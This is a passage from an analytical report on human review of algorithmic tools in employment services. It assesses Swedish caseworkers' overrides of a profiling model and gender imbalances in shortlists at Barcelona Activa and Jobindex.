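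Recent research still focuses on attitudes and adaptation, and there are few figures on how often staff reject suggestions from matching or generative tools. *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?* (2025) examines whether willingness depends on how much discretion a task requires, how much client contact it involves and what staff think of technology. The gap between the Danish votes and interviews suggests that willingness in a survey is a weak guide to use at work. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, reports that caseworkers must keep adjusting to new systems while the demands of their organisations also change. Operators may therefore have to learn when to distrust a tool while their other duties are changing.

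Tuite's 2026 presentation includes responses from 24 employment-service counsellors in Denmark, France, Ireland and Slovenia, as well as 22 unemployed people and 17 policymakers. Caseworkers want to control access to a tool's information, which Tuite sees as part of a long-standing practice of front-line staff preserving their discretion by managing and interpreting information. An operator does much the same when she skips three of the ten vacancies on her screen without telling the jobseeker, whether all three are bad suggestions or one is good.

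## Whether overrides improve decisions: evidence from Sweden

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) is the first study of an employment service to measure what happened to jobseekers when staff did not follow an algorithm's advice. The algorithm, used by the Swedish employment service, recommends support programmes rather than jobs. The data are from 2022 and concern a model that the service replaced in April 2023.

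On average, the caseworkers' overrides made the choice of who got support slightly worse. The reason is less clear, partly because the caseworkers may not have been aiming at the outcome the tool predicts.

### What caseworkers saw and could change

Jobseekers registered online and booked a remote meeting, which usually took place within two weeks. The software used 26 inputs from three sources: the person's own answers (such as age, education and desired occupation), the service's records of earlier unemployment, and data on the person's postcode area (including its median income and unemployment rate). The software predicted the probabilities of full-time and part-time work within six months and added them to give a score between 0 and 1.

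The recommendation depended on whether the score was above or below a cutoff. Until 7 September 2022, the cutoff was 0.2 for anyone unemployed for up to 250 days. From 8 September, it was 0.2 only for the first 180 days of unemployment and then rose the longer a person was unemployed. The same score could therefore lead to a recommendation of "search alone" in spring and "needs support" in autumn.

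Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the cutoff, so they could not tell a borderline case from a clear one. They saw only one of three categories:

- independent search, mostly with online tools;
- job search assistance, in which a private company provides coaching, help with CVs and job referrals;
- intensive support, such as vocational training, a language course or a fuller assessment at a local office.

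Caseworkers could correct the inputs and run the software again, which is also a form of human review. The recommendation changed in 5% of cases when they first profiled someone whom the software had already assessed at registration. Rambjer does not estimate whether these corrections helped.

The rules for overriding a recommendation depended on the category. Caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to move someone into it. They could switch people freely between independent search and intensive support. The table compares recommendations with decisions for a slightly larger sample than the one in the main analysis.

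| Software recommended | Caseworker chose independent search | Caseworker chose job search assistance | Caseworker chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Caseworkers moved nobody into the category that required a committee's approval, but they moved almost 11,000 people into intensive support, which did not require it. Having to give a written reason deterred them much less. The service strongly advised caseworkers to accept recommendations for job search assistance, yet they sent 40% of the people recommended for it to search alone. Polish counsellors, who also had to justify changes, hardly ever made any. Requiring a reason therefore doesn't always deter overrides, and its effect may depend on whether staff have an easy reason to give.

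Rambjer counts a decision as a deviation if it switches someone between independent search and any kind of programme. By this definition, caseworkers deviated in 13.5% of cases, but their agreement with the software in the rest does not necessarily mean they followed it. The software recommended independent search for about 90% of people and caseworkers chose it for about 87%, so the two would agree about 80% of the time by chance.

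Better evidence comes from borderline cases, where the recommendation mattered little. At the cutoff, the recommendation switches from a programme to independent search, but the share of people whom caseworkers sent to search alone did not jump. Like the Swiss caseworkers, the Swedish ones seem to have decided for themselves. Assadi reported in *En profilfråga* that when caseworkers disagreed with an earlier Swedish profiling tool, their own assessment usually prevailed.

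Caseworkers had good reason to be sceptical of the tool. It was right in 68% of cases, while random classification would have been right in 57%. The service had trained it on records with large gaps. In a manual check, 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or a course of study that was missing from the register. The service also had little data on individuals, so the tool relied heavily on postcodes and was poor at telling neighbours apart.

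### Who needs help and who gains from it

The Swedish government wants the service to prioritize people at high risk of long-term unemployment and also to raise employment. These aims can conflict. In an invented example, Anna and Erik are both unemployed, and there is one place on a training course.

| | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
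| Erik | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

Anna needs help more, but Erik would gain four times as much from the course. If Anna takes the place, the expected number of jobs between them is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. If Erik takes it, the number is 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85.

Rambjer combines the two aims in one formula for the value of giving someone a place:

value = α × (1 − chance without the programme) + (1 − α) × gain

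Here α is the weight on need, from 0 to 1. Anna's value is 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α) and Erik's is 0.55α + 0.20(1 − α). The two are equal when α is 0.375, so a government that puts more weight than this on need should choose Anna.

The software ranks people only by their chance of finding work without a programme, so it would always select Anna. This serves both aims only if people with a lower chance always gain more from a programme. Earlier research suggests that they do on average, but it compared broad groups, which could include many pairs like Anna and Erik. A caseworker who could recognise such pairs might improve on the software even if its forecasts were perfect.

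Rambjer uses two measures, one for each aim. The needs-based measure is the share of people left to search alone who find full-time work within six months. A high share suggests that the people left without support could manage without it. In the example, this measure is 45% if Anna takes the course and 20% if Erik does. The other measure is the share of all jobseekers who find full-time work, with or without a programme. Choosing Erik over Anna lowers the needs-based measure but raises total employment.

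### Judging a choice when only one outcome is visible

If Erik takes the course and finds a job, nobody can observe whether he would have found one without it. Comparing people whose recommendation the caseworker changed with everyone else does not solve this problem, because caseworkers may send the most motivated people to search alone, and those people would do well anyway.

The Swedish booking system allowed a better comparison. Jobseekers picked a time without knowing whom they would meet, and the service assigned meetings to caseworkers in no systematic way. Rambjer found that caseworkers who often deviated had met jobseekers very similar to those met by caseworkers who rarely did, based on characteristics such as age, education and country of birth. Caseworkers also had few other ways to affect the results, because private companies provided the job-search help and a separate unit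 monitored jobseekers.

Rambjer took the method for the needs-based measure from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail judges. Suppose the service wants to know what share of the people the software would not recommend for help would find work without it. Caseworkers helped some of these people, and how those people would have fared without help is unknown. If one caseworker helped nobody in this group, the share of her jobseekers in the group who found work would give the answer, since her jobseekers resemble those of other caseworkers.

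No such caseworker exists, but what she would have found can be estimated from the results of real ones. In an invented example, 62% of the people left alone find work when caseworkers leave 80% of this group alone, and 60% do when caseworkers leave 90% alone. A straight line through these points reaches 58% at 100%, which is the estimate for the whole group. Rambjer repeated the calculation for many cutoffs and compared each caseworker with the software at the same share of people left alone.

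The comparison needs to hold this share constant because giving more people support should leave a group that is more likely to find work. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, 91% of people would have searched alone, and 56.6% of those would have found work. The caseworkers actually left 87.4% to search alone, and 56.5% of those found work. The two job-finding rates are nearly equal, although the caseworkers' smaller group should have had the higher rate.

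In the bail study, the software recommended whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and 62 judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. At the same release rate, misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and almost 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

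The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious crime. Some people can evidently improve on an algorithm by using relevant facts it lacks, but most judges in the study didn't.

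### What the Swedish overrides did

Rambjer's main analysis covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. The table shows the needs-based measure for three ways of choosing who searches alone, each compared with choosing at random.

| Way of choosing | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|
| The software's original score | 2.8 points better |
| The software with the service's cutoffs | 1.8 points better |
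| The caseworkers' decisions | 0.5 points better |

The caseworkers' changes therefore lowered the measure by 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of caseworkers did better than the software, and 71% did better than random choice. (One sentence in the paper puts the caseworkers 0.5 points below random choice, but the paper's other figures are consistent only if they were above it.)

The cutoffs set by the service's managers lowered performance on this measure by another full point, almost as much as all the caseworkers' changes combined. They shifted support towards people who had already been unemployed for a long time and away from newly unemployed people at high risk. An agency that examined only its overrides would miss this effect.

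Total employment also fell. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low deviation rates. Going from no deviations to the average rate lowered the share in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the estimated loss was about 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant, although earnings were still around 3% lower. Most of the loss at six months came from changes in who received support, rather than from caseworkers putting more people into programmes.

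Rambjer tried to separate the effect of adding support from that of withholding it, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which kind of override did the harm. Rambjer nevertheless concludes that caseworkers gave programmes mainly to people whose job prospects suffered as a result. This may be true in the short run, but the evidence is weak. A service that wanted to restrict harmful overrides could not tell from this study whether to restrict additions or refusals.

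It is also hard to learn from the best caseworkers. Those who did better than the software had similar experience and pay to the others, and deviated from it slightly less often (12.2% of cases against 13.9%). Within six months, 42.7% of their jobseekers found full-time work, compared with 37.5% of the other caseworkers' jobseekers. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because Rambjer identified the better caseworkers by how many of the people they left alone found work.

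Luck also affects each caseworker's result, because a typical caseworker has fewer than 200 cases. Rambjer adjusted for this by pulling each result towards the average. The adjustment is sensible but can understate how much caseworkers differ, so the true share who beat the software may be higher than 20%.

### The reasons caseworkers recorded

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected job search assistance, and they wrote 86% of the reasons in their own words. Rambjer read and classified them, then looked at how many of the people sent to search alone found full-time work within six months. He compared this with 55.6%, the estimated rate if everyone searched alone.

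| Recorded reason | People | Employment compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would soon start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker expected the person to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Sat on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Already had help from a transition organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Declined to take part | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

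Transition organisations, funded by employers and unions, help people who have lost their jobs. People could be ineligible for the programme if they had this help, sat on a company's board or had a job lined up. These reasons account for almost three quarters of the cases in the table. In such cases the caseworker was mostly applying a rule, not disputing a forecast. A company director with no income may need help badly, so a caseworker who follows the rule will look like a poor judge of need. The service could fix this by changing the rule or adding the missing facts to the software, but not by improving caseworkers' judgement.

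A caseworker could insist that someone who declined the programme take part, and anyone who still refused risked losing benefits. Letting people who declined search alone lowered the needs-based measure, because few of them found work, but it respected their wishes and spared them a possible sanction. The measure counts these decisions only as failures to direct help to people at high risk.

The 502 people whom caseworkers expected to find work provide the best test of forecasting skill. About 62% of them found work, which Rambjer takes as a sign that poor forecasting cannot explain all of the caseworkers' shortfall. However, the benchmark covers all jobseekers, while these people had generally been unemployed for at least six months. Another analysis in the paper includes only 69 people whom caseworkers expected to find work. Of these, 35% found work if their caseworker did worse than the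 software, and 56% if their caseworker did better. Neither figure is clearly above the benchmark, and the paper does not explain why both are lower than 62%.

In Germany, van den Berg and colleagues found that caseworkers' forecasts added a little information to the algorithm's. Rambjer points out that the German comparison did not account for the caseworkers' own influence on whether people found work. Together, the two studies suggest that caseworkers have useful knowledge, but not that they know when to overrule a tool.

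The reasons in the table cover only about 15% of the overrides, because the rules did not require caseworkers to record a reason when they switched someone between independent search and intensive support. The service therefore cannot tell why caseworkers gave almost 11,000 people support that the software had not recommended.

### Immigrants and natives

The software recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers narrowed the gap to 15.3% versus 12.7%, mainly by giving support to more natives.

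Rambjer considers this fairer. The paper defines an allocation as fair if each group's share of places is inversely proportional to its average chance of finding work without help. For example, if natives had a 60% chance on average and immigrants 50%, immigrants should receive support 1.2 times as often as natives. The software actually recommended support for immigrants 2.4 times as often. After allowing for the groups' actual prospects, Rambjer estimates a bias of roughly seven percentage points against natives.

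This definition is open to challenge. The software recommends support only for people with the lowest scores, and a modest difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in the share of each group that scores that low. Suppose that prospects in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cutoff that selects 6.6% of one group will then select about 16% of the other, even if every forecast is correct. Some of what Rambjer calls bias may therefore accurately reflect who is at high risk, and some of the caseworkers' correction may have moved support away from people who needed it.

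The employment results do not show whether deviations harmed immigrants less than natives. For natives, deviation at the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. For immigrants, the estimated reduction was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Rambjer treats this as no effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that the reduction could have been as large for immigrants as for natives.

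The software recommended programmes slightly more often for women than for men (9.7% against 8.4%), while caseworkers chose them more often for men (14.3% against 12.3%). Rambjer counts this as a bias against women that the caseworkers introduced.

### Other aims and a short follow-up

Angelova and colleagues designed their method for decisions with a single agreed aim, and they warn that it is harder to apply where decision-makers may pursue several, as in sentencing. The law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who ranked defendants badly by risk was doing the job badly. Swedish caseworkers had more than one aim, because the service told them to consider the likely benefit of a programme as well as the person's prospects. A low score on the needs-based measure could simply mean that they often chose Erik over Anna.

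The employment results partly answer this objection. If caseworkers had been good at choosing people like Erik, total employment should have risen, but it fell within six months. Rambjer attributes this to caseworkers trying and failing to pick the people who would gain most. This is plausible, but the study has no direct evidence of what they were trying to do. Eligibility rules and jobseekers' wishes could explain part of the pattern.

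Six months is also a short time to judge a training course. *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026), a research review by the Swedish service, Arbetsförmedlingen, reports that labour-market training improves employment and earnings, particularly in the long run, and that people may search for work less effectively while training. Everyone for whom caseworkers added support went into the category that includes such training. When Rambjer left out people who were still in a programme at six months, the loss was only slightly smaller. This exclusion accounts for people who were too busy to take a job, but not for benefits that appear in the second or third year. Rambjer followed some people for up to 17 months and still found negative estimates, most of which were not statistically significant.

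Another weakness in the data is that the service did not record the final decision in a single place, so Rambjer had to infer it. People count as assigned to a programme if they started one within three months, if the caseworker referred them to a local office, or if they were recommended for job search assistance and the caseworker did not record a deviation. Most of the others count as searching alone.

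If a caseworker approved a course for someone who found a job before it began, the data would show that person as having searched alone and succeeded, which would make the caseworker look better. In other cases, a different caseworker may have arranged the programme weeks after the first meeting, which would make the comparison less clear and could make the first caseworker look worse. It is hard to say which error is larger.

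The needs-based result also relies on extrapolating beyond the data, though not far, because many caseworkers made almost no overrides. When Rambjer instead assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for the people whose results were unknown, the range was too wide to be of much use.

The study also excludes many of the people for whom a caseworker's judgement might matter most. It leaves out jobseekers under 25, some people with a history of long-term unemployment, and everyone local offices handled, including those who needed a translator or could not register online. The caseworkers in the study held remote meetings with people they had usually never met, so the findings provide little evidence about counsellors who have known a jobseeker for a year.

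Despite these weaknesses, the study is fairly good evidence that the average override did not help jobseekers in the short run. It somewhat supports narrowing caseworkers' discretion, though a loss of just over one percentage point does little to justify removing them from the decision. Fredriksson and Rambjer's *Prediction versus discretion*, a related project at Sweden's institute for evaluating labour market policy, is also examining whether caseworkers' performance differs between groups of jobseekers.

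### What changed in 2023

The service had gone in the opposite direction before these results appeared. Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) told the government that several reviews had found the original tool could be improved. The new model uses time unemployed as an input, not only in the cutoffs, and estimates what people's prospects would be without any programme. According to Rambjer, the new model is right in 74.9% of cases.

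Caseworkers now see a ranked list of the factors that mattered most to a recommendation, and they can override any recommendation without a committee's approval. Under the service's instructions, the tool's answer is one part of the evidence, and caseworkers decide based on their overall assessment, whether that answer is yes or no.

Sweden thus gave its caseworkers more freedom to overrule a more accurate tool. Overrides could get worse as a result, because there are fewer mistakes to correct. The list of factors might help caseworkers find those mistakes or distract them, as explanations did in the profiling experiment with college education. Rambjer's results do not show whether overrides got worse, because they all come from the old system.

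### How far the findings apply to job matching

The Swedish caseworkers had to judge whether a person would find any job within six months, which depends on many things that nobody can know from a short meeting. Overrides based on a single checkable fact, such as the lack of a bus to the printing works, should be right more often, but no study like Rambjer's has tested this yet.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A place on a programme costs money, and giving it to one person may mean refusing another. The Swedish evidence is therefore more relevant to choosing candidates for an employer's shortlist than to suggesting vacancies to a jobseeker.

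The conflict between aims also applies to matching. If an operator overrides the software to recommend a better job that takes longer to get, a study of employment after six months would count the override as harmful. A service therefore needs to decide what matching should achieve before it can judge which overrides are good.

Some evidence suggests that staff add value when they help people find vacancies. The Swedish service's 2026 review concludes that automated job suggestions can improve people's chances of finding work, but that traditional support from caseworkers has larger effects. Caseworkers suggest vacancies, but they also help with applications and encourage people to keep searching, so the larger effects may have little to do with correcting a ranked list. The review also warns that suggestions can displace other jobseekers when many people compete for the same local vacancies.

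An employment service could adapt Rambjer's design to test whether overriding job recommendations helps jobseekers. It would need to assign appointments to operators at random and record both the vacancies the software ranked highest and those the operator recommended. Researchers could then compare employment, pay and job retention between jobseekers who met operators with high override rates and those who met operators with low rates. Hires through any single recommended vacancy are rare, as the French experiments showed, so the study would have to count all the jobs people found and would probably need tens of thousands of appointments. Sweden's 130,705 decisions were only just enough to detect an effect at six months.

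## Whether human review corrects unfair or incomplete shortlists

The Swedish caseworkers met everyone whose recommendation they changed, but an operator who searches a database to draw up a shortlist for an employer sees only the profiles the search returns. She cannot review the excluded candidates unless she finds their profiles another way.

The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how well staff correct unfair or incomplete shortlists. At Barcelona's municipal employment service, analysts reviewed every list but shortlisted women less often than men for full-time and better-paid jobs. At Jobindex, a private Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of women and men than the software recommended. Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for themselves contacted the most even mix.

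### How Barcelona Activa draws up a shortlist

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers who send it vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022 and divided the process into seven stages.

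| Stage | Who decides | What nobody records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements are discriminatory |
| 2. The agency assigns it to one analyst | Agency | How that analyst's decisions compare with colleagues' |
| 3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| 4. The platform runs the search | Platform, using the analyst's terms | Which filters the analyst used |
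| 5. The platform returns some of the profiles | Platform | The excluded pool |
| 6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist | Analyst | The reasons for including or leaving out each person |
| 7. The employer interviews and chooses | Employer | What happened to most of the people on the shortlist |

By 2026 the agency had rules for the first and last stages, at least on paper. Under Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas*, its terms for employers, a vacancy may not discriminate by age, sex, nationality or many other characteristics. Employers must also report the result of the selection, and the agency can bar those who don't from opening new vacancies for three months.

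The choices in the middle are harder to check, and a single word can change who appears in the results. For example, an analyst searching for an office clerk might type *administrativo*, the masculine form of the job title. If the platform matches only that exact word, it will miss a woman who wrote *administrativa* in her profile. The analyst could discover this by trying both forms, but she has no reason to if the first results look plausible.

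Neither Barcelona Activa nor the auditors learned from TalentClue's vendor whether the platform matches exact words, similar spellings or similar meanings, how much weight each signal carries, or whether the vendor has tested the results for fairness. Talent Clue's product page, *Talent Pool*, advertises "the most powerful search engine in the history of search engines". It mentions search fields and Boolean searches, which combine terms with words such as AND and OR, but does not explain how the tool orders its results.

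This secrecy makes it hard to say what the analyst is reviewing. If the platform only applies her own filters and keywords, she is largely checking her own work, and any unfairness comes mainly from her choices, the employer's requirements and who registered. If it ranks people by semantic similarity or past hiring, the results also depend on judgements that she didn't make and cannot see. Galdón-Clavell warns that systems trained on past hiring reproduce its biases, but gives no evidence that TalentClue is such a system.

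An agency can still test a platform whose workings are secret. Barcelona Activa has its own register of candidates, so it could find out whom a search excluded by saving the results and comparing them with everyone registered at the time. It could also enter pairs of invented profiles that differ only in age or sex and see which ones the platform returns. It could run both tests without waiting for the information that European law will require vendors to provide.

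### Near-equal hiring and unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 93% of the rate for men. An audit of only overall hiring by gender would have found little wrong.

Galdón-Clavell also compared shortlisting rates for different kinds of job, using the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men:

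disparate impact ratio = 7.43 ÷ 9.45 = 0.786

Of every 1,000 women considered for these jobs, 74 were shortlisted. At the men's rate, about 20 more would have been. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is slightly below 0.80, the level that US practice treats as a warning sign. Neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
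|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time jobs and the lowest-paid jobs, and worse for the rest. The near-equal hiring figures do little to offset this, because the hiring data are the weakest. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results from employers. According to its records, analysts also shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates but forwarded only 0.518% to an employer, although employers are supposed to receive the shortlist. Recorded hires were therefore probably few, so even a fairly large difference between women and men might not be statistically significant.

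The audit's best indication of the analysts' own effect is how women's share changed between the candidates matched to vacancies and those shortlisted. The change was not statistically significant in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0% to 14.6%, so analysts shortlisted women at less than half the rate of men. It also fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of the matched candidates, it rose by 5 percentage points.

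If "matched" means the profiles the platform returned, the analysts' review mostly didn't change the balance of women and men. When it did, the balance usually shifted further towards the sex that already dominated the sector. This is some evidence against relying on review to correct a list, although the women in those sectors may have had less relevant experience.

The process also matched women to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. The gap appeared in 15 of the 20 sectors, so women's choice of sector cannot fully explain it. Working hours might explain some of it, because Galdón-Clavell does not report a comparison of men and women with the same hours in the same sector.

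People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but the data include effectively none at any stage. They may never have registered, employers or analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, and nobody recorded which filters they used, so the agency cannot rule out that employers or analysts excluded this group.

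### What the audit cannot separate

The dataset does not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the gaps could come from the mix of people who registered, the platform's filtering or the analysts' choices, and that the data cannot separate these causes. The audit is therefore good evidence that the service had unequal results it could not explain, but not that analysts discriminated.

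Education shows how the causes can overlap. Analysts shortlisted people in most of the higher education categories at rates 40–42% lower than the rate for high-school graduates. Women made up 58–62% of candidates in several of these categories. If employers with entry-level vacancies did not want overqualified candidates, women would have reached fewer shortlists even if nobody had considered gender.

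The audit's argument about preferences is less convincing. Galdón-Clavell says that women's preferences cannot explain the gap for full-time jobs, because analysts rather than candidates decide who is matched with a vacancy. But a chart in the same paper gives salary bands for the "role applied to", which suggests that candidates had some choice. Barcelona Activa also tells employers in its 2026 terms that it sends them a CV only after telling the candidate about the vacancy and checking that they are interested and available. If analysts did this in earlier years too, some women may have missed the shortlist because they declined a full-time job.

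Some of the largest gaps involve very small groups. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% of men, but that 3.51% is only ten of 285 entries. None of the 285 reached an employer, but only one or two would have at the rate for Spanish candidates, so this adds little evidence of a gap.

The figures on candidates from outside the EU are unreliable. Galdón-Clavell puts this group at 242 people and the share forwarded to employers at 0.077%. Even one person out of 242 would be about 0.4%, so the two figures cannot describe the same group.

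The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same years, which alone would narrow the gap in percentage points. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher seems to have improved as well, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9. Results that pool all five years may therefore overstate the gap in 2022.

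Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits of this kind. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, Eticas also belongs to the consortium behind the EU research project that funded the work. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies monitor fairness continuously and suggests that outside evaluators could support them, which would create work for organisations like Eticas. This is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, but the changes between 2017 and 2022 support checking more than once.

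### Three ways of finding candidates at Jobindex

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) draws on much better records of what staff did. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also works as a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, Jobindex has first shown them 100 candidates recommended by a model that compares the text of the vacancy with the text of each CV. Recruiters can ignore this list and go straight to a keyword search that does not use AI. The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender.

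The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For 37,070 of these jobs, recruiters checked the recommendations before searching for candidates. They skipped the recommendations for the other 21,695. To represent a service without human review, Kaya and Bogers selected the model's top candidates for each job, taking the same number that the recruiter had contacted.

Like the disparate impact ratio, Kaya and Bogers' fairness measure divides the proportion of available women who were selected by the proportion of available men who were. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, a ratio of 0.80 would mean that recruiters contacted 80 women for every 100 men. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names where necessary. The pattern was the same when they used only self-reported gender.

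| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Model's top candidates, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the recommendations and searched | 0.813 |
| Recruiter checked the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates contacted from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – candidates contacted from the later searches | 0.876 |

All three routes favoured men, but recruiters favoured them less than the model did. Jobindex had trained the model on candidates' responses to jobs that recruiters recommended. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned the biases of earlier recruiters, who could still see names and photos.

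The comparison pool is a weakness because it includes every CV that was online, not just those of people qualified for the job. Men account for 81.3% of the CVs in the electrician category, so a recruiter who contacted every qualified electrician would still get a low ratio. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing candidates within each of 87 job categories. Men were still over-represented in about 85% of them, including childcare, where the ratio was 0.73 and most of the CVs belonged to women. Differences in the occupations women and men choose therefore don't fully explain the over-representation. But neither this study nor the Barcelona audit could compare equally qualified people.

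### What a second search can add

A reviewer who can only work from the system's list can remove names but cannot add people the system missed. In a hypothetical example, eight women and eight men are suitable for a vacancy, and the software lists three of the women and seven of the men. The employer wants eight names. However carefully the reviewer checks the list, she can send at most three women. To send equal numbers of women and men, she would have to drop four suitable men and leave two places empty. If she searches again and finds one more of the suitable women, she can send four women and four men.

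The Jobindex results fit this explanation. For jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.791, so choosing from the list helped. Candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches for the same jobs had a ratio of 0.876. The three ratios for the checked jobs imply that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the recommended list, so the "human plus AI" result mostly reflects human searching.

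The Jobindex list was also unusually long, at 100 names, so recruiters had far more women to choose from than an operator with a list of ten. A job-centre operator with a short list and no time to search would be much closer to the invented example.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first made the recruiters' later searches fairer. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters decided for each job whether to check the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. It may simply have been easier to find women for the jobs where recruiters did check.

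The model's own results suggest this was the case. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the checked jobs and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies about 0.68 on the jobs where recruiters skipped the recommendations. For the full list of 100, the ratio was 0.659 on the checked jobs and, by the same calculation, about 0.61 on the others. The ratio was therefore about 0.03 to 0.05 higher on the checked jobs before any recruiter reviewed the lists.

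The recruiters' advantage on the checked jobs was similar in size. The ratio was 0.854 when they checked the recommendations and 0.813 when they didn't, a difference of 0.041. (Kaya and Bogers report a difference of 0.063 in the text, but that is the gap between 0.813 and the 0.876 for later searches.) These estimates are rough because ratios do not average exactly across jobs. Even so, the choice of jobs could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of checking the recommendations first.

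The finding that recruiters did better than the model is much more reliable. On the jobs where recruiters did not check the recommendations, their ratio was 0.813, against an estimated 0.68 for the model's top candidates. On the jobs where they did, it was 0.854 against 0.710. Each comparison is within one set of jobs, so recruiters' choice of which jobs to check cannot explain the difference. To find out whether the recommendations also help, Jobindex could show them for a randomly chosen half of its jobs.

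The high ratio in the later searches may also have a simpler explanation. A recruiter who has already contacted the best men on the recommended list doesn't need to contact them again when they appear in her search results. Women would then make up more of the new people she contacts, even if the recommendations did not change how she searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but this would have been difficult with names and gender hidden in the search results.

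They also report that the ratio rose over time on the checked jobs, possibly because recruiters learned to work with the model. Learning cannot fully explain the rise, because the ratio rose for the model's recommendations too. Nobody retrained the model during the study, so the mix of CVs or jobs had probably changed.

### Time, attention and who gets contacted

Recruiters' choices became more balanced as selection progressed, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny. When recruiters searched without the recommendations, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.693 for those whose full profiles they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers also think workload may explain why the results varied from month to month, since Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

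This is plausible, but the study does not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate. Alternatively, the keyword search might return too many men, so choosing on merit would make the list more balanced however quickly recruiters worked. If time matters, a job centre that uses software to shorten each search could lose some of the benefit of human review.

More balanced lists did not appear to make recruiters less successful. The correlation between the ratio for a job and the share of contacted candidates who responded positively was close to zero (0.067). However, more than 70% of candidates never replied, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

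Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, perhaps because the recruiters all used the same search tool. Retraining a few people with poor results would therefore change the overall balance very little. Barcelona Activa could not make a similar comparison because it had no way to review decisions across analysts.

### Why the two studies point different ways

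The studies' conclusions differ more than their results. In Barcelona, the ratios for full-time and better-paid jobs were between 0.76 and 0.83, and at Jobindex, the ratios for the people recruiters contacted were 0.81 and 0.85. The comparison is loose because the Barcelona figures cover candidates already paired with a vacancy, while the Jobindex figures cover everyone with a CV online. But in both places, staff had the final say over the list and still selected men at a higher rate.

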